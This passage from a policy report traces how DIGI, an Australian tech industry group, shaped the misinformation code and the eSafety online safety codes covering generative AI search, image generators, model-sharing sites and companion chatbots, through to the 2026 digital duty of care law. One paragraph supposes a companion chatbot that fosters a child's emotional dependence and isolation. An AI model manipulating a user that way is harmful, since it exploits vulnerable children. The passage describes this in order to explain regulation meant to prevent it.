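Other critics thought the bill too weak. In its *Submission* (2024), the environmental group Comms Declare asked the government to bypass industry codes and set a standard at once. Reset.Tech asked for the same. The Human Rights Law Centre expected the bill's self-regulatory measures to be ineffective and called for a legal duty of care to all users, in its *Submission to Inquiry into the Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation)* (2024). These groups wanted almost the opposite of what DIGI wanted, but their criticism also made the bill harder to defend.

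On 22 November, the Greens announced that they would vote against the bill, which meant it could not pass the Senate. In *Greens call for Government to withdraw mis & disinformation Bill* (2024), they objected, much as DIGI did, to leaving technology platforms to decide "what is true or false", but they also complained that the bill did not address the underlying problem. The committee recommended withdrawing the bill, and the government did so that month.

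### The code after the bill

With the bill gone, DIGI's code became what UTS (2025) called the "single instrument" governing misinformation and disinformation in Australia. DIGI opened a planned review of the code in September 2025. According to Medianet, Bose said the code had become "foundational to our policy response" and invited a wide range of people to take part in the review. The code was foundational in the sense that there was no law to rely on instead, but ACMA's reports give little sign of how well it works.

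The main question in DIGI's discussion paper was whether to remove misinformation from the code. This went further than DIGI's position in 2023, when it opposed enforceable rules on misinformation but supported ACMA's power to collect information about it. Under a code limited to disinformation, signatories would no longer have to give users a way to report a harmful falsehood shared in good faith. The UTS researchers opposed the change, as did other academics in *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2025).

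Consultation closed on 3 November 2025. DIGI promised to announce the next steps on its review page, *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025), but had posted no outcome there by March 2026, and no later announcement has been found. As far as the public record shows, the code still covers misinformation.

ACMA continues to assess the companies' reports, examine how they handle complaints and encourage other companies to sign the code. It cannot act on complaints from the public, according to its user guide, *Online disinformation and misinformation*. Someone who sees a harmful deepfake can report it to the platform, but can complain to DIGI only if the platform seems to have broken the code. The code offers no remedy if the platform never signed or, like X, has been expelled. The digital duty of care bill included protections from seriously harmful material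 and conduct, according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), but it is unclear how much false content these cover.

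## How did generative AI enter the online safety codes that DIGI helped to write?

Generative AI entered the codes in 2023, when eSafety held back a draft code for search engines because Microsoft and Google were adding AI to their search services. DIGI and five other associations rewrote the draft, and eSafety registered it that September. Later rules covered AI image generators, sites that distribute AI models, and companion chatbots. These rules have legal force, unlike DIGI's disinformation code, but a law Parliament passed in November 2026 is set to replace them.

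### How a code is made

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, eSafety starts the process by asking industry associations to draft a code, and they consult the public before submitting it. eSafety does not write codes itself, as it told an inquiry into the search engine rules (eSafety, 2025). If a draft falls short, eSafety can ask for changes before deciding whether to reject it and write a standard instead.

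A company that breaks a registered code can be fined only if it then breaches a direction from eSafety to comply, according to Medianet. Under a standard, eSafety can seek a penalty without first giving a direction. By getting a draft registered, the associations therefore also secured their members a warning before any fine.

DIGI was one of six associations that drafted the first set of codes, which dealt with illegal material such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist propaganda. The others were BSA, which represents software makers, and the four that later drafted the children's codes with DIGI. The six submitted eight drafts together on 18 November 2022. eSafety addressed its reply on the search draft, *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), to Bose and to John Stanton, who ran the Communications Alliance. This suggests that their two associations probably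 led the work. The published search code, eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2023), credits all six jointly, so it is hard to tell what DIGI itself contributed.

### The search engine code

The associations submitted their first draft of the search code twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2023 Microsoft and Google announced AI features for their search engines. The associations submitted a revised draft at the end of March, but eSafety thought it did not deal adequately with the addition of AI to search. On 31 May eSafety decided on the other seven drafts and reserved its decision on search.

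An ordinary search engine can lead someone to an abusive image that already exists, and its operator can respond by removing the page from the results. A search engine with an image generator can also make a new abusive image, in which case there is no page to remove. The usual way to detect such material is to compare files with a database of known images, which does not work on an image that has just been made.

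In eSafety's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse*, Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said the original code "would have been out of date before it commenced". The associations submitted a new version on 14 August 2023, and eSafety (2023) announced on 8 September that it would register that version.

The revised code mainly required search companies to reduce the risk that their results would lead to illegal material, and to prevent people from using built-in AI to generate synthetic versions of it. They also had to keep reviewing and improving their AI tools, and to research ways to help users recognise deepfakes.

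DIGI welcomed the decision. An unnamed spokesperson told RNZ (2023) that the drafters had "worked hard to reflect recent developments in relation to generative AI" and described the code as "codifying best practices for industry". If so, parts of the code may have required little more than the leading companies were already doing. Such a rule can still be useful, because it binds slower companies and stops the leaders from weakening their practices. Bose does not appear to have commented on the search code under her own name.

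The code came into force on 12 March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Internet Search Engine Services Code*. This was about 13 months after Microsoft announced its AI search engine. The redraft took less than eleven weeks. Most of the delay came from the earlier rounds of drafting and the six months companies had to prepare.

### The drafts eSafety refused

eSafety refused two of the eight drafts in June 2023, as Medianet reported. One covered "designated internet services", a broad category that includes many apps and websites as well as file storage such as Apple's iCloud. The other covered "relevant electronic services", such as messaging, dating sites and online games. eSafety wanted firmer commitments to find and remove known child sexual abuse material, including from private storage and messages. Such commitments are contentious because a company may have to scan files that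 its users regard as private.

eSafety wrote standards for both categories, and they took effect on 22 December 2024. The standard for apps and websites covers AI services that can generate illegal or other high-impact sexual or violent material. Their operators have to build in safeguards against it. A general-purpose image generator can fall outside this high-risk category if its controls make the remaining risk immaterial, so a company has a reason to add the controls before release.

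The same standard covers sites where developers upload AI models for others to download. Such a site may never see what a user does with a model, because the user can run it on a home computer. The standard therefore relies more on the site's terms of use and how the site enforces them. Enforcement can make harmful models harder to find, but the site cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

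These rules have had some effect. In November 2025 eSafety announced that a British company behind several "nudify" services, which use AI to produce fake nude images of real people, had withdrawn them from Australia after a formal warning. It also said that Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, had changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps against misuse. Separately, eSafety has taken Telegram to the Federal Court over terrorist material, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Internet law*. Because Telegram is a messaging service, that case probably rests on a standard eSafety wrote rather than an industry code.

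### Chatbots and the children's codes

The nine children's codes cover legal material meant for adults, including content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. DIGI and its partners consulted the public in October and November 2024 and submitted drafts in February 2025. The final draft of the search engine code followed on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online industry submitted final draft Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code*.

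eSafety registered three of the nine in June 2025, for search engines, business hosting and internet providers. It asked for further safety commitments on the other six, including those for social media, app stores and device makers, and registered them on 9 September. The first three codes took effect on 27 December 2025 and the rest on 9 March 2026.

The codes cover AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) lists services with companion features under the social media code. Broadly, a provider must assess whether its chatbot could produce sexual, violent or self-harm material for a child. If the risk is high, the provider must either prevent such output for all users or check that the user is an adult.

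Age checks can range from inspecting an identity document to estimating age from a selfie. Search engines must check the ages of logged-in users and filter results for those who are probably under 18. They must also blur pornographic and violent images by default for people who are not logged in. A teenager can avoid the age check by logging out, but will then see blurred images.

DIGI's position on these duties is found mostly in the text it helped to write, although that text is a compromise among five associations and a regulator that asked for more. It is too early to judge the results for chatbots. No fine or court case against a companion service under the children's codes is publicly known, and if a service settled quietly after a warning, there might be little public record of it.

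### Does industry drafting lower the bar?

The drafting history gives some support to critics who distrust codes written on behalf of the companies that must obey them. When eSafety decided on the 17 drafts across the two sets, it refused, held back or sought further commitments on nine. The March 2023 search draft is especially awkward for the industry because it did not satisfy eSafety on AI, even though Google and Microsoft knew their own product plans better than the regulator did.

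Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the statutory review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2024) called for a duty of care backed by compulsory risk assessments and measures to reduce risks. Such a law would start from the harm a service could cause, whereas the codes start from a list of measures the industry has proposed. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* reports that the official review of the Act also concluded that codes and standards had helped but were no longer enough.

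Inman Grant thanked the industry associations and search companies for their willingness to redraft and called the result "a robust code". A regulator working alone might have taken longer or demanded something a search engine could not do.

Neither side can prove its case from these codes, because nobody knows what eSafety would have written instead. The refusals show that the regulator was willing to reject weak drafts. But a draft only has to provide *appropriate* safeguards, not the best available, so eSafety may have had to register some codes weaker than the rules it would have chosen itself.

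### The under-16 ban

Bose opposed the ban on social media accounts for under-16s. In November 2024 she called it a "20th century response to 21st century challenges" and argued for age-appropriate online spaces and digital literacy instead. She also asked senators to wait for the findings of the age-checking trial, which was reasonable because the ban depends on platforms being able to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Parliament passed the ban later that month without the findings, but platforms had them before the ban took effect on 10 December 2025.

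eSafety enforces the ban together with the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which handles privacy. On 1 July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to strengthen enforcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*. Unlike the codes, the ban gave DIGI no draft to write, and it could influence the wording only by persuading ministers and members of Parliament.

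### The digital duty of care

DIGI (2024) made a submission to the official review that recommended the duty of care. The Department of Infrastructure's *Digital Duty of Care summary of consultation outcomes* (2026) reports that the industry later gave the idea qualified support, because it thought a duty could make regulation simpler and more certain but wanted the burden to be proportionate. The summary attributes those views to industry in general, not to DIGI. The government published its draft law in September 2026, after Bose's announced departure, and neither she nor DIGI appears to have commented publicly on the final version.

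The Australian Government promised a "risk-based and proportionate" duty in its *Govt response to the independent review Online Safety Act 2021*. That was close to what the industry wanted, and the final law does leave out low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website. But the bill became much tougher on large platforms in the Senate. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported that the Greens agreed to support it in return for changes including a higher maximum fine. The limit rose from $109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue, which is $5 billion for a company with $100 billion in revenue.

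The Greens also secured a right for users to sue platforms over harm. Until then, enforcement had depended mainly on eSafety, which has to choose its cases. Aashish Srivastava, a business law lecturer at Monash University, said in a statement that the right "could materially strengthen accountability" (quoted in So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Platforms must also assess the risks of addictive design features every year and let users turn off recommendation algorithms.

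The law covers AI chatbots directly, and for children it goes further than the codes. The children's codes may not apply to a companion chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old every night that it loves her and that her friends will never understand her, if it never mentions sex, violence or self-harm. The independent MP Kate Chaney proposed an amendment to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. The House passed it with government support, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Children can still use chatbots, but providers will have to protect them from that kind of design. This may be harder than blocking explicit words, because a warm reply that is harmless on its own can be part of a harmful pattern.

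Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vague definitions and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. DIGI had made much the same argument about the misinformation bill. The argument is partly valid here too, although much of the new law concerns how services work rather than which opinions they carry.

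Under the first powers to take effect, eSafety can now order the removal or blocking of apps and websites designed or used mainly to make fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The September draft put the repeal of the codes and standards in a separate schedule from the duty of care and included transitional provisions. If the final Act keeps that structure, the codes DIGI helped to write could remain in force until the duty takes over.
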